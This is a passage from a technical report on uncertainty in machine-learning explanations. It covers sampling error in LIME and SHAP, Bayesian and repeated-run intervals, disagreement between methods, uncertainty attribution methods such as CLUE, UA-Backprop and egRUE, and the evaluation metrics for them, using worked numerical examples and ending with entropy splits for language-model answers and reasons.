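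Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same scores every time. This hides the sampling error without reducing it, because every run uses the same perturbed copies of the input, however unrepresentative they are.

Monte Carlo dropout can similarly hide the disagreement between networks. If dropout stays on while LIME collects its outputs, each copy of the patch goes through a different network. As the number of copies grows, the score for crowding approaches 1.5 and its variance shrinks towards zero, because the disagreement averages out as noise. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the data determine the reasons. To preserve the disagreement, the analyst has to keep the same units switched off for a whole LIME run before sampling the next network.

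### Where LIME and SHAP get their sampling error

To explain an image, LIME divides it into regions and estimates one score per region:

1. Draw N random masks. A mask z has a 1 for each region that stays visible and a 0 for each region that LIME covers.
2. Run the network on each altered image and record its output f(z).
3. Give each altered image a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the image is to the original.
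4. Find the scores φ that minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − φ₀ − Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ)², summed over the masks.

KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression, with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values when every possible mask is included. Twenty regions have just over a million masks, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them.

If the output were a sum of separate contributions, a few dozen masks would normally recover them exactly, and two runs would agree. Sampling error arises because regions interact. Suppose the output is 4 when two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. With equal weights on the four possible masks, the best linear fit is −1 + 2z₁ + 2z₂, so each region scores 2, and the fit is off by 1 on every mask. Both regions would score 0 in a run that missed the intact image, and 4 in a run that missed the fully covered image. With many random masks, the standard deviation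 of each score is about 2/√N, which is 0.2 for 100 masks and 0.02 for 10,000.

### Credible intervals for one fixed network

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, made this regression Bayesian. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, place a prior on the feature scores and on the size of the fitting error, then use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over the scores, with the network's outputs for the altered copies as data. A 95 per cent credible interval for a score contains 95 per cent of its posterior probability. The posterior covers the coefficients of the linear explanation, while the network's weights stay fixed.

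Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the scores goes to zero as the number of copies grows, but the linear model still fits the network imperfectly. In the example with two regions, the interval is about 2 ± 0.39 with 100 masks and 2 ± 0.04 with 10,000, and the fit is off by 1 in both cases. A narrow interval means that another run would return nearly the same scores, but those scores can still describe the network poorly. Here each region scores 2 although neither has any effect alone.

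They compared the 95 per cent intervals with scores computed from far more copies, and report that the intervals were well calibrated and that their explanations were more stable than those of ordinary LIME and SHAP. They also derived an estimate called perturbations-to-go, which uses a small initial sample to predict how many more copies are needed for an interval of a chosen width. In the two-region example, an interval of 2 ± 0.1 takes about 1,540 masks in total.

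The calibration test measures only sampling error, because it compares the intervals with the answer the same method would give with unlimited copies. The intervals would narrow around (3, 0) for a network that computes 3x₁ and around (0, 3) for one that computes 3x₂. Both sets of intervals would be correct, but a doctor who saw only one set could not tell from it that the other network exists.

### Whether a pixel matters at all

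*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025) also measures estimation error on a fixed network, but it uses a yes-or-no answer instead of the size of a score. It explains feature extractors, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Its base method, RELAX, hides random parts of the image and measures how similar the new representation is to the original.

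They illustrate the idea with two pixels that score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2, where any score above 2 counts as important. Both pixels are clearly important, although the standard deviation makes the second look much more uncertain. Conversely, a pixel at 2.05 ± 0.1 has a small spread, but if its scores follow a normal distribution, it falls below 2 in about 31 per cent of runs.

REPEAT runs RELAX ten times. In each run, it marks a pixel as important if the pixel's score is above the average for that image. If p is the probability that a run marks the pixel, the pixel's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0 when all runs agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With enough random masks in each run, the ten maps would agree on nearly every pixel and the uncertainty would almost vanish, as estimation error should.

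The published formula departs from this idea by multiplying each "yes" by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map, to rank the important pixels. A pixel that is above the threshold in all ten runs, but with half the top score, gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, even though the runs agree completely. The effect is small with RELAX on the paper's example image, where the scores lie between about 0.79 and 0.81. It could be large with a base method whose scores vary more, such as KernelSHAP, which the paper also tries.

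Uncertainty maps should become more complex when random weights replace the trained ones, and Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues tested whether they do. A positive score is a pass. On the Pascal VOC photographs, REPEAT scored 0.48 with one feature extractor and 0.13 with another, while the four competing methods all scored below zero. But for three of those four, the uncertainty map came from randomly deleting half of the input values ten times and measuring the spread. That spread reflects sensitivity to a damaged image, so the test compared different quantities.

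### Noise in the input and the weights

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, treat an explanation as a function of the input, the network's weights and the method's own settings. They add random noise to the input or the weights and measure how much the explanation varies. They compare the result with an approximation from calculus. If J is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with each perturbed number, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then for small σ

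covariance of the scores ≈ σ² J Jᵀ

Halving the noise should therefore divide the variance by four.

They tried five methods on a digit classifier and on a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption. With noise in the weights, every method agreed with the approximation. But they perturbed only the weights of the last layer, and the fuel network's output is a linear function of those weights. Scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are therefore also linear in those weights, which makes the approximation exact for these three methods. The agreement is no evidence that the approximation holds for noise in earlier layers.

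Noise in the input gave more varied results. In the fuel network, small noise left the plain gradients unchanged, because a ReLU network is linear near almost any input. In the digit network, the variance of the gradient-based explanations stopped falling once the noise was small enough. Removing the ReLU units removed this plateau, and Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that ReLU limits how sensitive the explanations are to the input. Another possible cause is an input that lies exactly on a kink, where the slope of a ReLU unit changes. The gradient of max(0, x) is 0 just below x = 0 and 1 just above it, so symmetric noise of any size around x = 0 gives the gradient a variance of 0.25. Digit images have large areas of identical black pixels, which could put many units on a kink.

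LIME and KernelSHAP also reached a plateau, which Chiaburu and colleagues attribute to the methods' random sampling. This is consistent with the variance split, because if a small amount of noise adds aσ² to a sampling variance of 0.25, the total cannot fall below 0.25. Explaining the undisturbed input several times would measure the sampling variance directly.

Weight noise has been described as an approximation to epistemic uncertainty, and input noise as capturing aspects of aleatoric uncertainty. Weight noise measures how far the training data leave the model's reasons undetermined only if it resembles the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training. Noise of the same size on every weight has no connection to the data. Input noise is relevant when the scanner produces noisy images. Otherwise it measures how much the explanation changes when the image patch changes slightly,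 and this can be a large change even if the explanation of each patch is exact.

### Choices that more sampling cannot settle

LIME's scores depend on how much its copies may differ from the original. For example, a model's output might rise one-for-one with crowding until crowding reaches 1, then stay flat. For a patch with a crowding of 2, copies with crowding between 1.5 and 2.5 give a slope of 0, while copies spread evenly between 0 and 4 give a slope of 0.16. Each slope is correct for the range it covers. With enough copies, BayesLIME would put a very narrow interval around each slope, and the two intervals would not overlap.

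Changing the reference input has the same effect, even for methods that involve no random sampling.

SHAP values depend on how the method treats absent features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two approaches. One replaces an absent feature with values from a reference distribution, regardless of the other features. The other averages over the values the absent feature is likely to have, given the features that are present. In general, the two give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent. Suppose crowding and staining are always equal in the training slides, with a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the patch.

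| Network | Absent feature replaced independently | Absent feature inferred from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3x₂ | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |

When SHAP infers the absent feature, it divides the credit equally between the two features because either one can be inferred from the other. The variance between networks in the credit for crowding is then 0, compared with 2.25 under independent replacement. Whether the training data determine the reasons for a prediction therefore depends partly on what counts as a reason. Independent replacement suits someone checking which inputs an installed network uses. Inference credits features that carry the relevant information, even one that the network ignores, so its low explanation uncertainty could hide differences in how two networks work.

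Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they encountered disagreement between explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods satisfy different axioms. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and others that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

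That argument applies only to methods that accurately compute the quantities they define. Some disagreement is sampling error, which repeated runs would reveal. Some arises because a method doesn't do what it was designed to do, as when gradient times input assigns zero attribution to crowding even though crowding alone produced the output. An analyst should rule out both problems before treating a disagreement as a matter of choice.

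The variance across explanation methods does not measure uncertainty either. In the linear model 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is crowding and equals 2, the gradient for crowding is 3 and gradient times input is 6. Their variance is 2.25, the same as between the two groups of networks above, although nothing is unknown here. The values differ because the gradient is a rate of change and gradient times input is a contribution, so their average of 4.5 measures neither quantity.

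Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, make agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. They take no position on how much such explanations are worth in general. This training changes the network, and the resulting agreement between methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is right than agreement that arises without such training.

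### Rules that contradict each other

Some methods explain a prediction with a rule, such as "if crowding is above 1.2, then cancer". Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, studied rules from LUX, which fits a small decision tree around each case. A rule can be correct in its own region and still contradict the rule for a neighbouring region, because it doesn't state where it applies.

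They count two rules as contradictory if they predict different classes and their coverage overlaps by at least 1 per cent. The overlap is the number of nearby cases that both rules cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. A contradiction counts for more when the rules use the same features, and its weight is also adjusted for the rules' confidence. Each rule's contradiction score is an average over the rules of its k nearest neighbours.

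To reduce contradictions between two rules, the method takes the cases that both cover, finds the single threshold that best separates the conflicting predictions, and adds it as a condition to an overly general rule. It does this only if the rule still covers the case it explains. Across 1,350 combinations of settings on six tabular datasets, the contradiction score fell by 10.58 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from 5.68 per cent on sonar signals to 13.47 per cent on iris flowers. The rules' average F1 score, a measure of classification performance, barely changed, rising from 0.7481 to 0.7490.

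Under Bobek and Mozolewski's definition, narrowing a rule can increase its overlap with another, although they claim it cannot. Suppose one rule covers six cases and another covers three, with two in common, so the overlap is 2/7. If an extra condition narrows the first rule to just one of the shared cases, the overlap rises to 1/3. The average overlap still fell on every dataset, so decreases outweighed any such increases.

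They call the contradictions epistemic uncertainty. In this report's terms, the contradictions come from the choice of neighbourhood and from readers applying a rule outside it. The contradictions are also easier to resolve than conflicts between heatmaps, because the classifier gives each case one class. When two rules predict different classes for a case, at most one can match the classifier. However, the F1 score compares the rules with the true labels, not with the classifier's outputs, so its stability shows that the narrower rules still predict the labels about equally well, but not that they describe the classifier equally well.

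This gap matters in their second experiment, on a coal-cutting machine. They explained a random forest, a set of decision trees, that identifies what the machine is doing from its sensor readings. Whenever an explanatory rule contradicted a rule written by experts, they narrowed only the explanatory rule. The contradiction score fell by 69 per cent and F1 rose by 15 per cent. But if the classifier had relied on a shortcut, a rule that exposed the shortcut might well have contradicted the experts, and the procedure could have narrowed the rule that an auditor needed to see.

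### Explanations against different rival classes

*VOICE* measures variation between questions on a fixed network. Instead of explaining only why a network chose class P, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, also explain why it chose P rather than each of several rivals Q. The method has three steps:

1. Take the predicted class P and list the classes with a softmax probability above 0.00001.
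2. For each listed class Q, run the explanation method on the loss between P and Q instead of on the score for P.
3. Compute the variance of each pixel's score across the resulting maps and rescale it for display.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib present the variance of attributions across contrastive questions as the uncertainty of the explanation method. But for methods without random sampling, such as Grad-CAM, repeating the procedure on the same network and image gives the same map, so both parts of the variance split are zero. Suppose a network's logits are 3x₁ + 3x₂ for cancer, 3x₁ for inflammation and 0 for healthy tissue, where x₁ measures crowding. On a patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the attributions are (3, 3) for why the network predicts cancer rather than healthy tissue, and (0, 3) for why it predicts cancer rather than inflammation. Both attributions are exact, yet the attribution to crowding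 has a variance of 2.25 across the two questions. This variance arises because crowding separates cancer from healthy tissue but not from inflammation, which is useful for a doctor to know.

*VOICE* motivates its method with the law of total variance, applied to the network's output when an explanation masks part of the image. The residual term in the resulting equation is a variance of predictions, but a *VOICE* map contains variances of attributions, so the equation does not show that the map measures the residual.

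Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested four gradient-based methods on six networks, using 500 ImageNet photographs. They measured how much each explanation overlapped with its uncertainty map, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the overlap was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. On five of the networks, the overlap was higher for wrong predictions with all four methods. On the sixth, a Swin Transformer, it was lower for wrong predictions with two of the methods. For one of these, Grad-CAM++, the difference changed direction when they raised the threshold for counting a pixel. A second measure, the uncertainty map's mean divided by its standard deviation, was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of network and method.

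The maps contain some information about whether a prediction is wrong, but part of it may come from the softmax scores. An unsure network usually gives more classes a probability above 0.00001, so the variance includes more maps. Using the same number of rival classes for every image would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

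## Finding which inputs make a network unsure

When an ensemble gives a tissue patch an uncertain diagnosis, a doctor may want to know which part of the patch caused the uncertainty, so she can rescan it or order another test. She needs an uncertainty attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to the predictive uncertainty.

Suppose two networks compute the logit gaps 3x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is crowding and x₂ is dark staining. For a patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gaps are 5 and 1, which give cancer probabilities of 0.993 and 0.731. Crowding contributes 3 in both networks, so it adds nothing to the variance. Staining contributes 2 in one network and −2 in the other, so it averages to 0 but causes all of the output's variance of 4. The average attributions for crowding and staining are therefore (3, 0), and the uncertainty attributions are (0, 4).

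The same feature can also influence both a prediction and its uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a very large house, whose size drives the predicted price and makes it uncertain because the training data contain few houses like it.

For these two networks, the attributions vary only for staining, so explanation uncertainty and uncertainty attribution agree. They differ when the networks' disagreements about features cancel out, as with 3x₁ and 3x₂, because there is then no disagreement about the output to attribute. They also differ when both networks compute 2x₁ − 2x₂, because the explanations are certain but an uncertainty attribution could still divide the prediction's 1 bit of entropy between the features.

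### Searching for an input that would be less uncertain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explain an uncertain prediction by finding a similar input on which the network would be more certain. Their method, CLUE, uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns such a list back into an input. CLUE has four steps:

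1. Encode the original input x₀ to get a starting value for z.
2. Decode z into an input x and compute the network's uncertainty about it, H(x).
3. Adjust z by gradient descent to reduce H(x) + λ Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, where λ sets the penalty for changing the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times, then display the difference between the final x and x₀.

Searching over z keeps the result plausible. Changing the pixels directly can lower the uncertainty by adding what looks like random noise, which doesn't help the user understand why the network was unsure.

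The change that lowers uncertainty most may not involve the feature that caused the uncertainty. For the networks 3x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂, the total entropy is 0.58 bits. Reducing staining from 1 to 0 makes the networks agree and lowers the entropy to 0.28 bits. Raising crowding by the same amount, from 1 to 2, lowers it to 0.08 bits, because both networks then give cancer a high probability. If both patches are plausible under the generative model, CLUE will favour changing crowding, even though crowding did not cause the disagreement. Its output is therefore better read as a description of a patch that the network could classify confidently.

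Antorán and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students one case the network was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then asked whether it would be certain about a third. Ten students took each version of the survey. They were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62 per cent when it was either chosen by other people or random (the same figure for each), and 53 per cent when it came from a single step along the uncertainty's gradient. CLUE helped students predict when the network would be unsure, but the study did not test whether the features CLUE changed had caused the uncertainty.

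In a separate test, Antorán and colleagues generated artificial data from a known model and measured how much uncertainty CLUE and two alternative methods removed for a given change in the input. CLUE did best in both comparisons on handwritten digits, but in only two of the eight on tabular data, where it also tied in one.

CLUE also depends on the quality of its generative model. A weak autoencoder smooths away odd details when it reconstructs an image, and this alone can lower the network's uncertainty. CLUE then highlights whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

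### Tracing uncertainty back with gradients

An older approach needs no generative model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) divides the uncertainty of a predicted number into an epistemic and an aleatoric standard deviation, then computes how fast each one changes with each feature. Averaging the absolute values of these rates over a test set gives every feature two sensitivities, one for each kind of uncertainty.

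They tried this on 500 points from the function

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε

where ε is random noise. The first feature determines the shape of the curve, and its high values are rare in the data. The second determines only how noisy the points are. The epistemic sensitivity duly came from x₁ and the aleatoric sensitivity from x₂.

Their results for a ship's gas turbine show how a sensitivity differs from a contribution. The air temperature and air pressure at the compressor inlet never varied in the dataset. The network learned that neither affects the prediction, but both had high epistemic sensitivity because any other value would be unfamiliar. An engineer should know this before running the turbine in different weather. But the high sensitivity cannot explain why the network was less sure about one recorded case than another, because neither feature varied between cases.

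In 2023, Wang, Joshi and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, proposed a method that divides up the whole uncertainty, so that the pixel scores add up to it. Their method, UA-Backprop, works backwards from the entropy:

1. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so each class's term becomes its share of the uncertainty.
2. Each class passes its share to the logits, mostly to its own.
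3. Each logit divides its share among the pixels, using a heatmap of that logit whose values are all positive and add up to 1.
4. The method averages the resulting maps over the sampled networks.

In the third step, Wang, Joshi and colleagues take absolute values to make the heatmap positive. This removes the signs of the contributions, which matter most for epistemic uncertainty. Staining's contributions of 2 and −2 both become 2. Crowding contributes 3 in both networks, so it gets the larger share of the uncertainty even though the networks agree about it. Individual shares can therefore be wrong even though completeness guarantees that they add up to the right total.

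UA-Backprop did well in a test on real images, in which Wang, Joshi and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far epistemic uncertainty fell. When they blurred up to 2 or 5 per cent of the pixels, the largest reduction averaged 61 per cent across four datasets and both limits, compared with 58 per cent for Blur IG (a variant of integrated gradients) and 39 per cent for CLUE. The ranking varied by dataset. At the 5 per cent limit, CLUE was slightly better than UA-Backprop on handwritten digits, and Blur IG was clearly better on photographs of house numbers.

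### Comparing attributions across an ensemble

Bley and colleagues keep the signs that UA-Backprop discards. They explain each member of an ensemble with an ordinary attribution method and compute the covariance of every pair of feature scores. For M members,

Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (Rᵢ,ₘ − R̄ᵢ)(Rⱼ,ₘ − R̄ⱼ)

where Rᵢ,ₘ is the attribution of feature i in member m and R̄ᵢ is its average over the members. If the attributions are complete, the entries of this table add up to the variance of the output, by the variance identity. The diagonal entries, where i = j, measure what single features contribute to the uncertainty, and the other entries measure what pairs contribute jointly.

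A table of pairs is hard to read when there are many features, so Bley and colleagues give two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The first keeps only the diagonal. The second adds up each feature's row, which divides every joint contribution equally between the two features involved. For the patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1, three pairs of networks give:

| Networks | Diagonal scores | Row sums | Variance of the output |
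|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 3x₁ and 3x₂ | (2.25, 2.25) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second pair, the networks' attributions differ in the same direction for both features, so half of the output's variance comes from the features jointly. In the third pair, the joint contribution is negative and cancels the features' separate contributions. The diagonal scores are the variances of the attributions, so they measure explanation uncertainty whether or not the output is uncertain. Only the row sums always add up to the output's variance.

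#### Which pairs cause doubt

Bley and colleagues used joint contributions to study German electricity prices. They trained ten networks to predict the next day's hourly prices and treated disagreement between them as a sign of volatility. In February 2020, a storm brought three days of very high wind power. Around midnight during the storm, the combination of high renewable production and low demand contributed strongly to the disagreement. This led Bley and colleagues to examine residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. Scores for single features would not have revealed the role of this difference as directly. When residual demand is low, fossil-fuel plants may sell below cost to avoid the expense of cutting their output. Over the whole month, the networks disagreed more when residual demand was low.

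#### Removing the features with the highest scores

The main evaluation used seven datasets, each with an ensemble of ten networks that predict a number. Bley and colleagues removed features in order from highest score to lowest, replacing each with a value that was plausible given the remaining features, and recorded how the ensemble's variance changed. A small area under the resulting curve means the variance fell quickly. They averaged the area over the 100 most uncertain test cases in each dataset, then repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout.

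| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LRP covariances, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| LRP covariances, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient times input covariances, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
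| Gradient times input covariances, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal scores from LRP have the best averages, but they are not the best on every dataset. For the ensemble on kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, sampled Shapley values did better, with 0.357 against 0.375 for the diagonal LRP scores.

Two rows near the bottom are almost identical because, in a ReLU network without biases, the row sums are exactly half the scores that gradient times input gives for the variance. For the first pair of networks above, the variance is 4x₂², so its gradient at x₂ = 1 is 8 and gradient times input gives 8, twice the correct value of 4. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the two methods can differ only because real networks have biases. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from leaving out the joint contributions.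 This is surprising, since they are part of the uncertainty. Bley and colleagues suggest that joint contributions describe only the immediate surroundings of the input and become unreliable once several features have changed.

The result also connects uncertainty attribution to explanation uncertainty, because ranking features by their diagonal scores is the same as ranking them by how much their attributions vary across the ensemble. On these datasets, removing the features with the most uncertain attributions was a good way to reduce the prediction's uncertainty.

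#### Faces with hats and glasses

Bley and colleagues also tested whether the scores can be used to find gaps in the training data. They trained five networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female using only images without eyeglasses, and another five using only images without hats. When the networks were given images containing the missing item, that item was a main source of their uncertainty. After further training on the omitted images, the uncertainty attributed to the item fell, and accuracy rose from 97.9 to 98.2 per cent for eyeglasses and from 98.0 to 98.3 per cent for hats.

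This is close to a test with a known answer, but the choice of images made it easier. Bley and colleagues measured the effect on the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most after the further training, which are the images where the missing item was most likely to have caused the uncertainty.

### Explaining noise that the networks agree on

Covariances between networks cannot explain aleatoric uncertainty. If every member has learned that blurred patches are hard to classify, the members agree and all the covariances may be zero. In 2025, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, dealt with this by training a single network to predict its own noise. The network has one output for the expected value μ and another for the variance σ². They first train it to predict μ alone, and then minimise

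log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

For a given error y − μ, this loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance for the kinds of input it tends to get wrong. Because the variance is an ordinary output, any attribution method can explain it.

To check the explanations, Iversen and colleagues generated data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the expected value and five determined only the size of the noise. They averaged the scores over 200 test cases at a time and counted how many of the five noise features were among the five with the highest scores. Choosing five features at random would find about 7 per cent of them.

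| Method | Most uncertain cases | Random cases | Least uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance output | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients on the variance output | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| LRP on the variance output | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| InfoSHAP | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| CLUE | 85% | 5% | 2% |

InfoSHAP, by Watson and others, trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then explains the second model. CLUE performs far worse on the less uncertain cases because it searches for changes that reduce uncertainty, and when a case is already certain there is almost none to reduce. Explaining the variance output also shows which features make a prediction reliable.

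Averaging over 200 cases made the task easier. When Iversen and colleagues ranked the features separately for each case, SHAP on the variance output found 70 per cent of the noise features and LRP found 41 per cent. The noise features in the data were also separate from the rest, whereas in practice one feature often affects both the expected value and the noise.

The choice of attribution method mattered even more for images. Iversen and colleagues made pictures with two handwritten digits, a white one that set the label's expected value and a grey one that set its noise. LRP placed 94 per cent of the variance attribution on the grey digit, but integrated gradients placed only 38 per cent there, though both explained the same kind of variance output.

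A variance output can also include more than true noise. Where the network fits the data badly, it makes large errors and learns a high variance, even though a better model or more data would reduce those errors. The loss also does not constrain the predicted variance for inputs unlike any in the training data. Iversen and colleagues therefore recommend using a method for epistemic uncertainty alongside theirs.

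### Unusual values in medical records

A method published in August 2026 looks for input values that are both surprising and important. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, add a decoder to a diagnostic network and train it to rebuild the input from the network's internal features. Each feature's uncertainty attribution is then

reconstruction error × importance for the prediction

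The importances add up to 1 and come from expected gradients, a method that is similar to integrated gradients but averages over many reference inputs. The sum of the products is the overall uncertainty, called egRUE.

In one example, the network wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but had a healthy diet. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, and smoking accounted for 0.48 of it. An oncologist commented that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. This is a sensible request, but the score supports it less than it seems to, because it does not measure how much the risk of cancer varies between light and heavy smokers. A high reconstruction error means that the decoder could not recover his smoking status from the network's internal features.

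Multiplying by importance can also hide uncertainty. In the gas turbine data, the network had learned to ignore the inlet temperature, so egRUE would give an unfamiliar temperature a score near zero, while sensitivity analysis correctly marks it as a danger.

Wang, Duell and colleagues tested egRUE on two sets of health records and two of medical images. They report that it improved reliability, meaning the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the prediction error, by 151 to 330 per cent over deep ensembles. The upper figure, for colorectal cancer, is misleading because the ensemble was a weak baseline that tended to be less certain when its error was smaller. Its correlation was −0.262, against 0.602 for egRUE, and dividing the difference by 0.262 gives 330 per cent. The entropy of the prediction, which needs no decoder, reached 0.703 on the same data. For lung cancer, egRUE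 was slightly ahead of entropy, at 0.688 against 0.676.

egRUE's explanations are therefore the stronger argument for using it. In a study with medical experts, the explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with the uncertainty score alone.

### How to check an uncertainty attribution

Each of these methods was introduced with its own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues proposed a common set of eight metrics covering five properties. Two of the metrics in the table have two versions, one based on cosine similarity and one on rank correlation.

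| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | How fast uncertainty falls after removing the top features |
| Consistency | Repeatability (two versions) | How similar the scores are in repeated runs |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | How much the scores change after a small change in the input |
| Compactness | Complexity | How widely the scores spread over the features |
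| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Whether a feature moves up the ranking when it takes an extreme value |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity (two versions) | How well the scores match a calculation of how uncertainty should spread |

Schiller and colleagues introduced conveyance specifically for uncertainty attributions. It asks whether added epistemic uncertainty reaches the scores of the features that ought to receive it. For tabular data, they set one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and compare its old and new ranks:

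relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that moves from 10th place to 2nd scores 0.8. The formula is based on the assumption that the extreme value made the network less certain, but it doesn't measure whether this happened.

Schiller and colleagues applied the metrics to the diagonal scores of five attribution methods on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, and of four methods on handwritten digits. On the wine data, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP averaged about 0.7 for rank improvement, while sampled SHAP scored −0.50 and LIME −2.0. Random rankings of 11 features would average −0.65, because a feature can gain at most 10/11 but lose as much as 10. SHAP's result is therefore about what chance would produce, and only LIME's is clearly worse, although Schiller and colleagues read both negative values as a sign that the altered features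 moved down the ranking.

The second conveyance metric has a different weakness. It compares the scores with a linear approximation of how random changes inside the network affect the attributions. On the wine data, the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.98 and 0.99 when individual weights in the last layer were randomly switched off. As in the weight-noise test by Chiaburu and colleagues, changing only the last layer makes the approximation exact for gradient times input and integrated gradients, so a nearly perfect score was inevitable.

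The metrics often disagreed. With dropout on the wine data, the rank correlation between repeated runs of SHAP was 0.005, so its ranking of the features was essentially random. Yet SHAP scored only slightly worse than LRP on feature flipping (1.22 against 1.12, where lower is better) and best of the five methods on relative input stability. The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated across test cases, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data.

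Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and their results support this conclusion. They warn in particular about feature flipping, the test most earlier studies relied on. Like pixel flipping, it can produce inputs unlike the training data, which can add new uncertainty. This would explain why every method scored above 1 with dropout on the wine data, as if removing the supposed causes of uncertainty had increased it.

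Using all eight metrics does not solve the problem, because none compares the scores with a cause known in advance. The five noise features in Iversen and colleagues' data allow that comparison for aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, the experiment using photographs without hats or eyeglasses comes closest. A fairer version would score the methods on all test images containing the missing item, including those whose uncertainty hardly changed after further training.

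## Uncertain answers and uncertain reasons in language models

A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers with the same weights. The model can also generate reasons for its answer, which form a chain of thought when they are written as a series of steps before the answer. Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought is part of the model's output, so it varies from run to run as the answer does.

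Temperature controls how much the runs vary. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most probable token nearly every time and returns almost the same text on each run. Like a fixed random seed in LIME, this hides the variation without reducing the model's uncertainty. The runs all use one set of weights, so they do not show whether a retrained model would give the same reasons.

### Splitting the entropy

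The chain rule for entropy separates uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the reasons:

H(answer, reason) = H(answer) + H(reason given answer)

H(answer) is the predictive uncertainty. H(reason given answer) is the average entropy of the reasons among samples with the same answer, weighted by how often each answer occurs.

Suppose a language model is told that Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and is asked how many Steven has. All ten sampled responses give the correct answer, 28. In five, the model adds 11 to 17, and in the other five it solves the equation x − 11 = 17. The answer entropy is 0 and the reason entropy is 1 bit. Similarly, the networks 3x₁ and 3x₂ gave the same prediction for different reasons. The table lists both entropies, in bits, for this case and three others.

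| Ten samples | H(answer) | H(reason given answer) | H(reason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All add and answer 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All answer 28, five by adding and five by the equation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five add and answer 28, five subtract and answer 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All add, but five slip and answer 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When half of the samples subtract, the answer depends on the method, but when half make a mistake, all the samples still use the same method. The chain rule splits the entropy the same way in both cases, and only the entropy of the reasons alone, in the last column, differs.

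If a reason determines the answer, H(answer) cannot exceed H(reason), so answers can vary only if reasons do. The same is true of complete attributions. The slips in the last row are an exception because "adding" names a method but omits the details of the calculation. The full text of each calculation, including the slip, would determine the answer.

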